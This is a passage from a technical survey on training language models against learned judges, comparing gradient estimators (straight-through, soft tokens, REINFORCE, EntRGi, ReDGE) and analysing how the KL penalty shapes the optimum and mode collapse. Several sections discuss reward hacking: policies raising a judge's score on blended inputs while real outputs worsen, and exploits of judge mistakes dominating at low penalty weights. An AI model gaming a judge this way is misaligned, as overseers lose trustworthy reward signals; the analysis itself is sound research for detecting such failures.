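This is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.45. A policy that starts at $p = 0.4$ has an expected reward of 0.68, and training moves it to B, with a reward of 0.60. The true gradient is $+0.2$ throughout training. More samples do not help, because the gradient estimate is wrong on average.

An auditor would at least see this failure, because the recorded reward falls. But in the previous example, which used soft tokens, the recorded score can rise to 1.26 while the outputs get worse.

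The two formulas describe judges that agree on every actual output and differ only on blends of outputs. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that the true gradient depends only on the scores of actual outputs, whereas these estimators depend on how the scoring function extends to blends. Even thorough testing on text therefore cannot establish that a judge's gradients are useful.

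Which method fails also depends on the extension. With the first formula, the average straight-through gradient is $4.2 - 4p$, which is positive for every $p$ from 0 to 1, so straight-through training reaches A while soft tokens settle on a blend. With the second formula, soft tokens without noise follow the same gradient as straight-through, $-1.8 + 4p$, so they also end at B if the policy starts with $p$ below 0.45. The highest blended score is still at A, so for soft tokens B is a local maximum and not a surrogate gap.

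### Why the bias arises

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, show where the straight-through error comes from. The true gradient depends on the differences in score between pairs of tokens. For tokens $i$ and $j$ with embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$, the average straight-through gradient replaces this difference with a straight-line prediction:

$$f(e_i) - f(e_j) \;\approx\; \nabla f(e_j) \cdot (e_i - e_j).$$

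The prediction is exact if the judge is linear between the two tokens. Otherwise it is reliable only for small steps, and replacing a token is not a small step. In the second example, the predicted change in score from switching to A, using the slope at B, is $-1.8$, but the actual change is $+0.2$.

Liu, Dong and colleagues propose a correction called ReinMax, which averages the slopes at both tokens. In the second example, this gives $(-1.8 + 2.2)/2 = 0.2$, the correct answer. Gourevitch and colleagues confirm that ReinMax is exact whenever the scoring function is quadratic. The first example has a cubic term, and there ReinMax gives 2.2 instead of 0.2, which is the right direction but eleven times too large.

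With three or more tokens, the average straight-through update may not be the gradient of any objective. The judge's slopes can point from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, and no single score can increase at every step of that loop. The surrogate gap is then undefined, because there is no surrogate optimum to compare with the judge's maximum.

### GRADE: a comparison on a language model

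*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) compared these methods on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. The task was to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone, using at most 64 new tokens. The judge was another copy of Qwen3-4B with a small classifier on top, which Nel trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. Each method ran for 250 training steps with an effective batch of 16 prompts and a KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$).

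The comparison included two forms of the sampling gradient. One was REINFORCE with a running-average baseline. The other was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method that takes several steps on each batch and limits how far they can move the policy.

| Method | Mean test reward | Standard deviation of gradient | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | about 2 hours |
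| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | about 1 hour |
| Soft tokens | 0.590 | 68.44 | about 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported | about 1.5 hours |

The straight-through estimator clearly produced the highest scores in this run. The test prompts were new, but the classifier that scored the outputs had also supplied the training reward. The result therefore shows how well each method raised this classifier's scores, not whether the reviews were more positive or better written.

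Straight-through training also moved the policy much further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, compared with close to zero for REINFORCE. REINFORCE may have made little progress in 250 steps, and each of its steps took half as long, so the comparison is weak evidence of where the methods would end up with more training.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a divergence of 10 to 12 gives a penalty of 1.0 to 1.2, which is at least as large as the highest possible reward if the reward is a probability. If the reported divergence is the same quantity as in the training objective, the straight-through policy's reward minus its penalty is negative. The starting model has no penalty and cannot have a negative reward, so it would score higher on that objective.

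Nel attributes the success of straight-through training to its low gradient variance. The standard deviation was about one-seventeenth of REINFORCE's, but this comparison is hard to interpret without the size of the average gradient, because a method with tiny gradients has a tiny standard deviation even if they are mostly noise. Nel also sketches a proof that Gumbel-softmax gradients have no more variance than the sampling gradient under mild conditions. In the experiment, however, the soft-token gradients varied more than a thousand times as much as REINFORCE's, and their size sometimes exceeded 200.

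The soft-token result applies only to high temperatures. Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training stopped after 250, with the temperature still at about 1.82. The judge therefore received heavily blended tokens throughout training, while the test used actual tokens. Lower temperatures might have reduced this mismatch, but they could also have made the gradients more erratic.

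Actual tokens also did better in a similar comparison in another field. *GeoMotionGPT* (2026) reports that, in a system that converts human movement into discrete codes, removing the straight-through step raised the final validation error from 0.36 to 0.99 and left 323 of the 512 codes unused.

### EntRGi: mixing soft and actual tokens

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) introduces EntRGi, a method that moves between the two kinds of input. It is designed for diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of blanks and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. At each step, the method adjusts the logits for the remaining blanks to raise the judge's score, then samples a token for one of them. The model's weights stay fixed, so the gradient steers a single output instead of training the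 policy.

Tejaswi and colleagues define two errors for each blank. Let $q$ be the model's probabilities for that position, $e_{\text{soft}}$ the average embedding under $q$, and $e_{\text{hard}}$ the embedding of a token sampled from $q$. The vocabulary error is the distance from the soft embedding to the nearest actual token, and the approximation error is the distance between the soft and sampled embeddings:

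$$\mathcal{D} = \min_k \lVert e_{\text{soft}} - E_k \rVert, \qquad \mathcal{E} = \lVert e_{\text{hard}} - e_{\text{soft}} \rVert,$$

where $E_k$ is the judge's embedding of token $k$. Soft inputs have no approximation error, but the judge may misjudge them because they are unlike anything in its training data. Straight-through inputs have no vocabulary error, but the program computes the slope at one point and applies it at another.

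Both errors are small when the model is nearly certain of a token, and both can be large when it is unsure. EntRGi measures this uncertainty by the entropy $H(q)$, which is zero if one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, if all $K$ tokens are equally likely. The judge receives

$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}} + w\,e_{\text{hard}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K}.$$

The input is mostly soft at low-entropy positions, where the soft input is already close to an actual token, and mostly sampled at high-entropy positions. For the model in the main experiments, the maximum entropy is about 11, so the sampled token gets a weight of about 0.09 at a position with an entropy of 1 and about 0.45 at a position with an entropy of 5. Intermediate inputs are still blends, so the judge's score during guidance is not a lower bound on the highest score it can give to actual text.

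Tejaswi and colleagues tested the method on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, with prompts from three benchmarks. They generated four outputs per prompt and scored the finished text with the same judge that had guided generation. The table gives the average score of the best of the four outputs at two sampling temperatures. The sampling temperature divides the model's logits and is separate from the Gumbel-softmax temperature.

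| Benchmark | Sampling temperature | Soft tokens | Straight-through | EntRGi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.1 | 2.19 | 2.95 | 3.07 |
| JudgeBench | 0.1 | 0.68 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| RM-Bench | 0.1 | 3.33 | 4.72 | 4.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.7 | 3.95 | 3.62 | 3.91 |
| JudgeBench | 0.7 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 2.44 |
| RM-Bench | 0.7 | 5.45 | 5.11 | 5.70 |

The best of four outputs scores higher with straight-through inputs than with soft ones on all three benchmarks at a temperature of 0.1, but soft inputs do better on all three at 0.7. Even at 0.1, soft inputs gave a higher average score across the four outputs, for example 1.62 against 1.47 on RewardBench 2. Straight-through guidance samples new tokens for every gradient step, which probably makes the four outputs differ more and so improves the best of them. This may partly explain the reversal, because ordinary sampling at 0.7 already varies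 the outputs.

EntRGi had the highest best-of-four score in five of the six comparisons and was within the margin of error in the other. Its lead over the better of the two simpler methods was often small. The direction of the weighting seems to matter. When Tejaswi and colleagues reversed it, giving soft inputs to the uncertain positions, the average score on RewardBench 2 fell from 2.20 to 1.79.

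LMUnit, a separate and much larger judge that rates text from 1 to 5, also scored the outputs. At a temperature of 0.7 on RewardBench 2, EntRGi scored 4.25, a modest improvement over the 4.15 for choosing the best of four outputs without guidance.

Tejaswi and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps per blank-filling step and report that LMUnit's scores collapse beyond four, which they interpret as over-optimisation. Their detailed results show a milder decline. Averaged over three sizes of guiding judge, LMUnit's score on RM-Bench fell from 4.12 with four steps to 4.03 with five, and it barely changed on the other two benchmarks. The guiding judge's own scores on RM-Bench also fell slightly on average, so the fifth step may have been a poor update rather than a successful exploitation of the judge.

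The same guidance can produce training data. Tejaswi and colleagues generated guided outputs and trained the model to make them more likely. After the same number of steps, the average reward was up to 0.90 higher than with a version of GRPO for diffusion models, which uses only the judge's scores. Their method was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings, because computing gradients through the judge is slow.

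### ReDGE and the choice of blend

Gourevitch and colleagues' own method, ReDGE, instead constructs the blend by starting with random noise and moving it towards the tokens over a few steps, using an exact formula rather than a trained network. With one step, it reduces to the straight-through estimator. The noise level at the final step acts like the temperature. If it is too low, the blend is almost always a single token and the gradient vanishes.

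A diffusion model that could solve only about 1% of Sudoku puzzles without help solved 89% when guided by ReDGE, compared with around 85% for the strongest existing methods. Straight-through did substantially worse. The ranking changed when each cell's probabilities were optimised directly, without the diffusion model. The best methods then solved well over 90% of puzzles, while ReDGE and Gumbel-softmax did worse.

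In a third test, the judge was CLIP, a neural network that scores how well an image matches a caption. ReDGE and straight-through performed about equally well, and both did far better than ReinMax. ReinMax is exact for the Sudoku score because that score is a sum of squared errors and therefore quadratic. It isn't guaranteed to be exact for a neural network, and a formula that is more accurate for simple functions can evidently be less useful for a complicated judge.

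### Matching the method to the judge

If the judge is a black box that returns only a number, the sampling gradient is the natural choice. Zekri and Boullé (2025) show in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* that it also works for diffusion language models, where the policy's probabilities are harder to compute. They contrast it with the method in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, which designs DNA and proteins by backpropagating through the whole generation process with Gumbel-softmax. That method needs a differentiable reward and uses a lot of memory at scale.

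A developer could train a differentiable copy of a black-box judge and use the copy's gradients. But even a copy that matches the original on every text can have different slopes between texts, as the two one-token examples show. A developer who uses a copy should still score the finished outputs with the original judge.

The sampling gradient works even when the judge and the policy have different tokenizers, because the program converts the policy's output to text, which the judge then splits into its own tokens. Soft tokens and straight-through need a judge embedding for each of the policy's tokens, and Nel recommends considering PPO when the vocabularies differ. Tejaswi and colleagues instead set the embeddings of unmatched tokens to zero. About half of one model's vocabulary had no match in the judge's, yet guidance still raised its best-of-four score on RewardBench 2 from 1.77 to 2.80.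 But the unmatched tokens receive no gradient, so the judge cannot steer the model towards a good output that depends on them.

If a judge returns only pass or fail, the slope of its output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The sampling gradient still works because the probability of passing changes smoothly with the policy. The other methods can be used if the judge's underlying score is available, but training then maximises that score instead of the pass rate.

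The developer has more options when the judge can run locally and shares the policy's tokenizer. Straight-through is a reasonable option if the sampling gradient is too noisy, and it avoids the inflated scores that soft tokens can produce. Jang and colleagues also describe methods that use the judge's gradient to reduce noise without introducing bias. These methods use the gradient to predict each sample's score, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and add back the prediction's average effect on the gradient. If the prediction is poor, the estimate is noisy but still correct on average.

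Before relying on straight-through updates, a developer can test them on a sample of the policy's outputs. For each output, the program replaces one token with a likely alternative, rescores the text with the judge, and compares the actual change in score with the change predicted from the slope. In the second one-token example, a single swap would reveal the problem. For soft tokens, the developer can convert the blends into actual tokens and score the text again. If the blended scores are much higher than the text scores, training is improving inputs that the policy can never produce.

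## Setting the penalty for leaving the starting model

The gradient method affects whether training reaches the surrogate's optimum, while a KL penalty changes the optimum itself. The size of that change depends on the penalty's weight $\beta$ and on how often the starting model already produced the best outputs.

### The tilted distribution

For a single prompt and any policy $q$, the penalised objective introduced earlier is

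$$J_\beta(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, turns this into a single divergence. Because $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine:

$$J_\beta(q) = -\beta \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The values in the denominator don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper probability distribution, the tilted distribution:

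$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes

$$J_\beta(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

Only the last term depends on $q$. It is zero if $q$ is the tilted distribution and negative otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum.

Because an exponential is always positive, every output that the starting model could produce keeps some probability. Outputs it could not produce stay at zero. A positive probability can still be negligible, so a model trained with this penalty can collapse onto a few outputs, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it cannot. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider two outputs that start out equally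 likely and differ in reward by 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.001, a common setting, the output with the higher reward becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

### When the best output overtakes a rival

Dividing the tilted probabilities of two outputs cancels $Z$. For a best output $b$ and a rival $c$,

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(b)}{\pi_\beta(c)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(b) - r(c)}{\beta}\right).$$

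The best output is more probable than the rival when this ratio exceeds 1, which means

$$r(b) - r(c) \;>\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives three outputs probabilities of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and the judge scores them 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The table shows the optimum at four values of $\beta$, with the surrogate gap in the last column.

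| $\beta$ | Output scoring 0.6 | Output scoring 0.8 | Output scoring 1.0 | Expected reward | Surrogate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | below 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The best output becomes more likely than the most common one when $\beta$ falls below $0.4/\log 900$, or about 0.059, but more likely than the middle one only when $\beta$ falls below $0.2/\log 99$, or about 0.0435. At $\beta = 0.05$, perfect training therefore still produces a policy whose most likely output scores 0.8.

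These thresholds depend on the scale of the reward. If the judge's scores ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, every threshold would be 100 times as high. A value of $\beta$ copied from another project is of little use unless the two projects' rewards have the same scale.

Even if the best output becomes more probable than each rival, the policy may still rarely produce it, because there can be many rivals. Suppose one output scores 1.0, another 10,000 score 0.9, and all of them start out equally likely. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best output is 7.4 times as probable as any single rival, but the policy produces it only 0.07% of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, the policy produces it 69% of the time.

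### A bound on the surrogate gap

An auditor rarely knows the reward of every output, but can bound the gap knowing only the starting probability of the best set, $\rho$. Restricting the starting model to the best set, with relative probabilities unchanged, gives a model that always earns the maximum reward $M$. Each of its outputs is $1/\rho$ times as likely as before, so its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/\rho)$ and its penalised score is $M - \beta \log(1/\rho)$.

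The tilted distribution scores at least as well, because it is the optimum. Its penalised score also cannot exceed its expected reward, because the penalty is never negative. Together these facts give

$$M - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}[r(y)] \;\leq\; \beta \log \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

In the three-output example, $\log(1/0.001)$ is about 6.9, so the bound is 0.69 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.14 at $\beta = 0.02$. The true gaps are 0.30 and 0.001. The bound can be much closer to the true gap. If the best output starts with a probability of one in a million and every other output scores 0.55 less, the optimal model at $\beta = 0.05$ produces the best output about 6% of the time. The gap is then 0.52 and the bound is 0.69.

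The bound on the gap grows with the logarithm of the best set's rarity under the starting model. For the same $\beta$, it is only twice as large when the set's starting probability is one in a million as when it is one in a thousand. The bound can be much larger for long outputs if only one exact text earns the top score. A particular 500-token text might have a starting probability of $e^{-500}$, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 would then require $\beta$ to be 0.00002 or less.

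### Pass/fail judges and the filtered model

Dymetman points out that with a pass/fail judge, the best set contains every output that passes, so all policies that always pass have the same expected reward.

The KL penalty breaks this tie. Let $s$ be the starting model's pass rate. For any policy $q$ that always passes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{filtered}}) + \log \frac{1}{s},$$

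where the filtered model is the starting model restricted to passing outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The last term is the same for every such policy, so the filtered model has the lowest penalty. If the starting model writes passing answers A and B with probabilities 0.006 and 0.004 and otherwise fails, the filtered model writes them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before renormalising, so passing outputs keep their starting proportions at every $\beta$. As $\beta$ falls, the optimum approaches the filtered model but never equals it, because failing outputs keep a shrinking but nonzero probability.

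### Choosing beta from a target pass rate

The same factor gives the optimum's pass rate, $\mu$. The odds of passing start at $s/(1-s)$, and the penalised optimum multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\operatorname{logit}(\mu) - \operatorname{logit}(s)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Raising the pass rate from 1% to 99% requires a $\beta$ of about $1/(4.595 + 4.595) = 0.109$. Halving $\beta$ reduces the optimum's failure rate from 1% to about one in a million. For pass/fail judges, the gap therefore shrinks much faster than the general bound as $\beta$ falls. At $\beta = 0.109$, the bound is 0.50, while the true gap is 0.01.

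Dymetman recommends thinking in terms of the target pass rate because it is hard to predict the result from $\beta$ alone. Reaching a 90% pass rate requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the starting model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time.

Prompts within one training run differ in the same way. With $\beta$ at 0.109, the optimum passes 99% of the time on a prompt where the starting model passed 1% of the time, but only 9% of the time on a prompt where the starting model passed 0.001% of the time. This fits a finding in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) that the penalty helps capable starting models generalise but can hold back weak ones.

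A developer can estimate $s$ for each prompt by sampling from the starting model and running the judge. If none of 1,000 samples pass, the pass rate is probably below 0.3% but could be far lower, so the formula gives no usable value of $\beta$.

### Policies that cannot represent the filtered model

A network may be unable to represent the filtered model, even if it can easily memorise one passing answer. Dymetman argues that in that case, lowering $\beta$ pushes training towards a few passing outputs. As $\beta$ falls, a small advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs any difference in KL divergence.

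Dymetman illustrates the trade-off with five outputs, whose starting probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three pass, so the filtered model writes them with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. He compares two imperfect candidates. The broad one passes 93% of the time and keeps the passing outputs in their starting proportions. The concentrated one passes 98% of the time but writes the third output 88% of the time.

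The broad candidate is much closer to the filtered model, with a total variation distance of 0.07 compared with 0.54 for the concentrated candidate, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. However, the concentrated candidate has a higher penalised score when $\beta$ is below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both at low $\beta$, but a network limited to these two candidates can't represent it.

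Dymetman then trained a small autoregressive policy, which writes tokens in order. Each output is three tokens long, and each token is 0, 1 or 2. An output passes if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible outputs pass. The starting model passes about 35% of the time. In the trained policy, the last token can depend only on the middle one, so the policy cannot use the first token when choosing the last. Because the example is small, Dymetman calculated every gradient exactly.

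| $\beta$ | Entropy | Most probable outputs after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000: 37%, with the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000: 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0, so nearly all of its variety is gone by $\beta = 0.1$. Eight different starting models gave similar results. At $\beta = 0.02$, the trained policies had an average pass rate of 99.6% and an average distance of 0.70 from the filtered model.

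Dymetman notes that policies of the same limited kind can get much closer to the filtered model, with a distance of about 0.37 in the main example. But the policy of this kind that is closest by another measure passes only 39% of the time, barely more often than the starting model.

The policy's limitation explains only part of the collapse. To pass every time, the policy needs the middle token to determine the first, so it can use at most three of the nine passing outputs. It could keep 000, 111 and 222 by copying the first token twice. It would still always pass, and its KL divergence would be lower than that of a policy that writes only 000, so its penalised score would be higher at every positive $\beta$. Any policy of this kind that always passes must lose six passing outputs, but losing 111 and 222 as well is a failure of training. It resembles the earlier case in which independent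 token choices settled on BB although AA scored higher.

Another of Dymetman's tests supports this reading. When he let the last token depend on both earlier ones, the policy could represent the filtered model, but training at low $\beta$ still collapsed. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate $\beta$ substantially reduced this collapse. Developers can therefore try lowering $\beta$ in stages, much as Staines and Barber shrink their noise.

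*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a related problem. If the penalty is weak enough to allow nearly maximal reward, the probability of the best outputs can fall exponentially before the penalty pulls the policy back. This can happen even with exact gradients and a policy that can represent any distribution.

### Whether the objective is designed to collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to the optimum itself. When rewards differ and $\beta$ is small, the exponential puts almost all the probability on the outputs with the top score. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a similar result for strategies, meaning groups of outputs that solve a problem in the same way. If the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to $\beta$, the optimum puts almost all its probability on that strategy.

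If two correct proofs earn equal rewards and the starting model writes one 15 times as often as the other, the ratio is the same at the penalised optimum, and lowering $\beta$ does not change it. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimum has little variety whenever the starting model strongly favours one correct answer.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, defend the filtered model as a target because it removes wrong answers and keeps every correct one the starting model could produce. They attribute the loss of variety to how training approximates this target. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$, the reverse KL, penalises a policy heavily for producing outputs that are improbable under the target, but only lightly for omitting probable ones.

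Both sides accept the same formula but disagree about whether a rare correct answer should stay rare. For a developer who needs only one good answer per prompt, neither kind of lost variety lowers the judge's score. Lost variety matters more when users want several different answers, or when the answer the judge scores highest may be wrong.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their argument by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. Across several values of $\beta$ and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model produced more often.

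This result fits their theory only partly. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the starting model almost never wrote 2, a run that gives only one answer has moved away from the optimum. A run that settles on 2 has even reversed the starting model's preference for 1. The experiment is therefore better evidence of collapse during training than of collapse at the optimum.

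### What the penalty protects

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists three common reasons for using the penalty: to prevent drift away from natural language, exploitation of the reward, and loss of earlier abilities. The tilted distribution shows how the penalty preserves fluency. If a judge checks only for harmful content, a clear answer and a garbled one may receive the same score. The penalised optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the starting model, so the garbled answer stays rare. Without a penalty, a policy that writes only garbled answers is also optimal.

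The penalty can also preserve variety in practice, despite the collapse at low $\beta$. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each proof automatically. They tested it on 200 unseen problems, with 256 attempts at each. After GRPO training without a penalty, the model failed every attempt on 21 hard problems that the starting model had sometimes solved. With $\beta = 0.1$, it failed every attempt on only three such problems.

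The penalty also slowed improvement. With the penalty, 34 problems moved from medium difficulty to easy, compared with 62 without it. Medium problems were those the starting model solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, and easy problems were those the trained model solved in at least 80%.

The penalty's protection against a flawed judge is harder to separate from its drawback, which is that it suppresses rare excellent answers. Suppose the third output in the earlier example scores 1.0 only because it exploits a mistake by the judge. The optimal model produces it 3% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.02$. The formula depends only on reward and starting probability, so an exploit gets the same probability as an excellent answer that matches it on both. Lowering $\beta$ to make rare excellent answers more common therefore also makes rare exploits more common.

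The protection is stronger when an honest answer can get the same score as the exploit. Suppose a pass/fail judge passes 1% of the starting model's samples, and one in a thousand of those passes is an exploit. In the penalised optimum, exploits still make up one in a thousand passes, however small $\beta$ is. This doesn't help on prompts where only exploits pass.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that a limit on KL divergence guarantees few exploits only if the limit is small and the starting model rarely produced them. Even a KL divergence of about 6.2 can take an exploit from one in a million samples to half of them. Nel's straight-through training reported a divergence of 10 to 12, so the model could have moved that far or further.

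### Changing the penalty instead of its weight

Some methods try to keep more of the best outputs without simply lowering $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which raises the reward of good outputs that the starting model rarely produced. It chooses a threshold for a good score and a common good output $z$ as an anchor. Every output $y$ above the threshold then receives

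$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Substituting this into the tilted distribution cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all outputs above the threshold become equally likely. In the test with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced the two answers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on creative questions. On a judge not used in training, MARA scored between 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO.

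If the threshold is below the maximum, MARA removes any preference for the best output over others that clear the threshold, and it cancels the penalty's protection against unusual text among those outputs. With $\beta$ at 0.01, a strange text whose log-probability is 200 below the anchor's gets a bonus of 2, twice the full range of a judge that scores from 0 to 1. MARA is therefore safest when the judge is reliable on unusual text.

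*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests dividing each reward by the policy's probability of that outcome. Without a KL penalty, this makes the policy's probabilities proportional to reward. With a pass/fail judge, all passing outcomes become equally likely. In the three-output example, though, the best output gets a probability of only 0.42, and the gap from the maximum is about 0.17.

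*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead penalises only changes in the relative probabilities of correct outputs. The ordinary penalty also penalises passing more often, which accounts for the filtered model's entire penalty of $\log(1/s)$. Without that part, the filtered model gets the full reward and no penalty, so the surrogate gap is zero for any positive $\beta$. In tests on mathematics problems, this conditional penalty gave higher performance than an ordinary one of similar strength. Its disadvantage is that on prompts where only exploits pass, nothing discourages the policy from using them every time.

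Another option is to reverse the divergence and penalise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, q)$, known as the forward KL. This penalty becomes large if the policy stops producing outputs that the starting model often produced. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports experiments in which models trained with a forward KL penalty used several styles of solution, while those trained with the reverse KL used one.

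GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for the forward penalty:

$$q(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is slightly larger than the maximum reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their starting ratio. But the gap behaves differently. It is the average of $M - r(y)$ under this distribution, and since $\Lambda$ exceeds $M$, each output contributes less than $\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The total gap is therefore less than $\beta$, however rare the best output was.

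In the three-output example at $\beta = 0.1$, the forward penalty gives the best output a probability of 0.73, compared with 0.03 under the reverse penalty. If that output is an exploit, the forward penalty offers much less protection at the same $\beta$.

Kruszewski and colleagues also change the divergence, but they measure it from the filtered model instead of the starting model. A parameter sets where their method falls between the forward and reverse KL. Models trained with settings near the forward KL solved the most Lean problems within 256 attempts, and those trained with settings near the reverse KL had the highest success rate per attempt.

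### Checking which penalty the code applies

These formulas describe a training run only if its code applies the intended penalty. The code estimates the KL divergence from samples, and Shah and colleagues show that an estimator can give the correct divergence on average but still have the wrong gradient.

The simplest estimator is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each sampled token. Multiplying it by $\beta$ and subtracting the result from the reward gives the correct gradient. If it is instead differentiated as part of the training loss, its gradient averages zero, so at any $\beta$ it adds noise but no penalty on average. In tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Shah and colleagues found that this mistake made training unstable at several values of $\beta$.

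GRPO commonly uses another estimator, $\rho_t - 1 - \log \rho_t$, where $\rho_t$ is the starting model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Differentiating it in the loss also gives a biased gradient for the reverse KL, because the average gradient for each token is that of the forward KL. Training still remained stable in Shah and colleagues' tests. If the three outputs in the example were single tokens, a developer who expected $\beta = 0.1$ to hold an exploit at 3% could find it at 73%.

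An auditor can test the result directly. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution shows that, at the reverse-KL optimum,

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta \log Z$$

for every output to a given prompt. In the three-output example at $\beta = 0.1$, all three outputs give 0.652. If the values differ, the policy has not reached the optimum, or the code applied a different penalty. The auditor should include samples from the starting model, because a collapsed policy rarely writes the outputs it has abandoned. A good output with an unusually high value is one that training has made too rare.

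## Choosing what the judge returns

Suppose a judge assigns probability $v(y)$ to output $y$ being acceptable. The developer can use as the reward $v$ itself, its logarithm, its logit $\log\frac{v}{1-v}$, a verdict that equals 1 when $v$ reaches a threshold, or the share of passes when the judge votes several times.

### One probability, several averages

Strictly increasing transformations of $v$, such as the logarithm and the logit, preserve the ranking of outputs, so they leave the set of best outputs unchanged. They also leave the optimum unchanged if the policy can represent any distribution and there is no KL penalty.

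They can still reverse the ranking of two suboptimal policies. Suppose every output of policy A gets a probability of 0.6, while half of policy B's outputs get 0.99 and the other half get 0.1.

| Reward | Average for A | Average for B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.545 | A |
| Verdict, threshold 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Verdict, threshold 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| Majority of five votes | 0.68 | 0.50 | A |
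| Log-probability | −0.51 | −1.16 | A |
| Logit | 0.41 | 1.20 | B |

The logarithm is steepest near 0, so B's bad outputs lower its score a lot. The logit is steep at both ends. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, as much as going from 0.5 to 0.91, so B's near-certain passes outweigh its failures.

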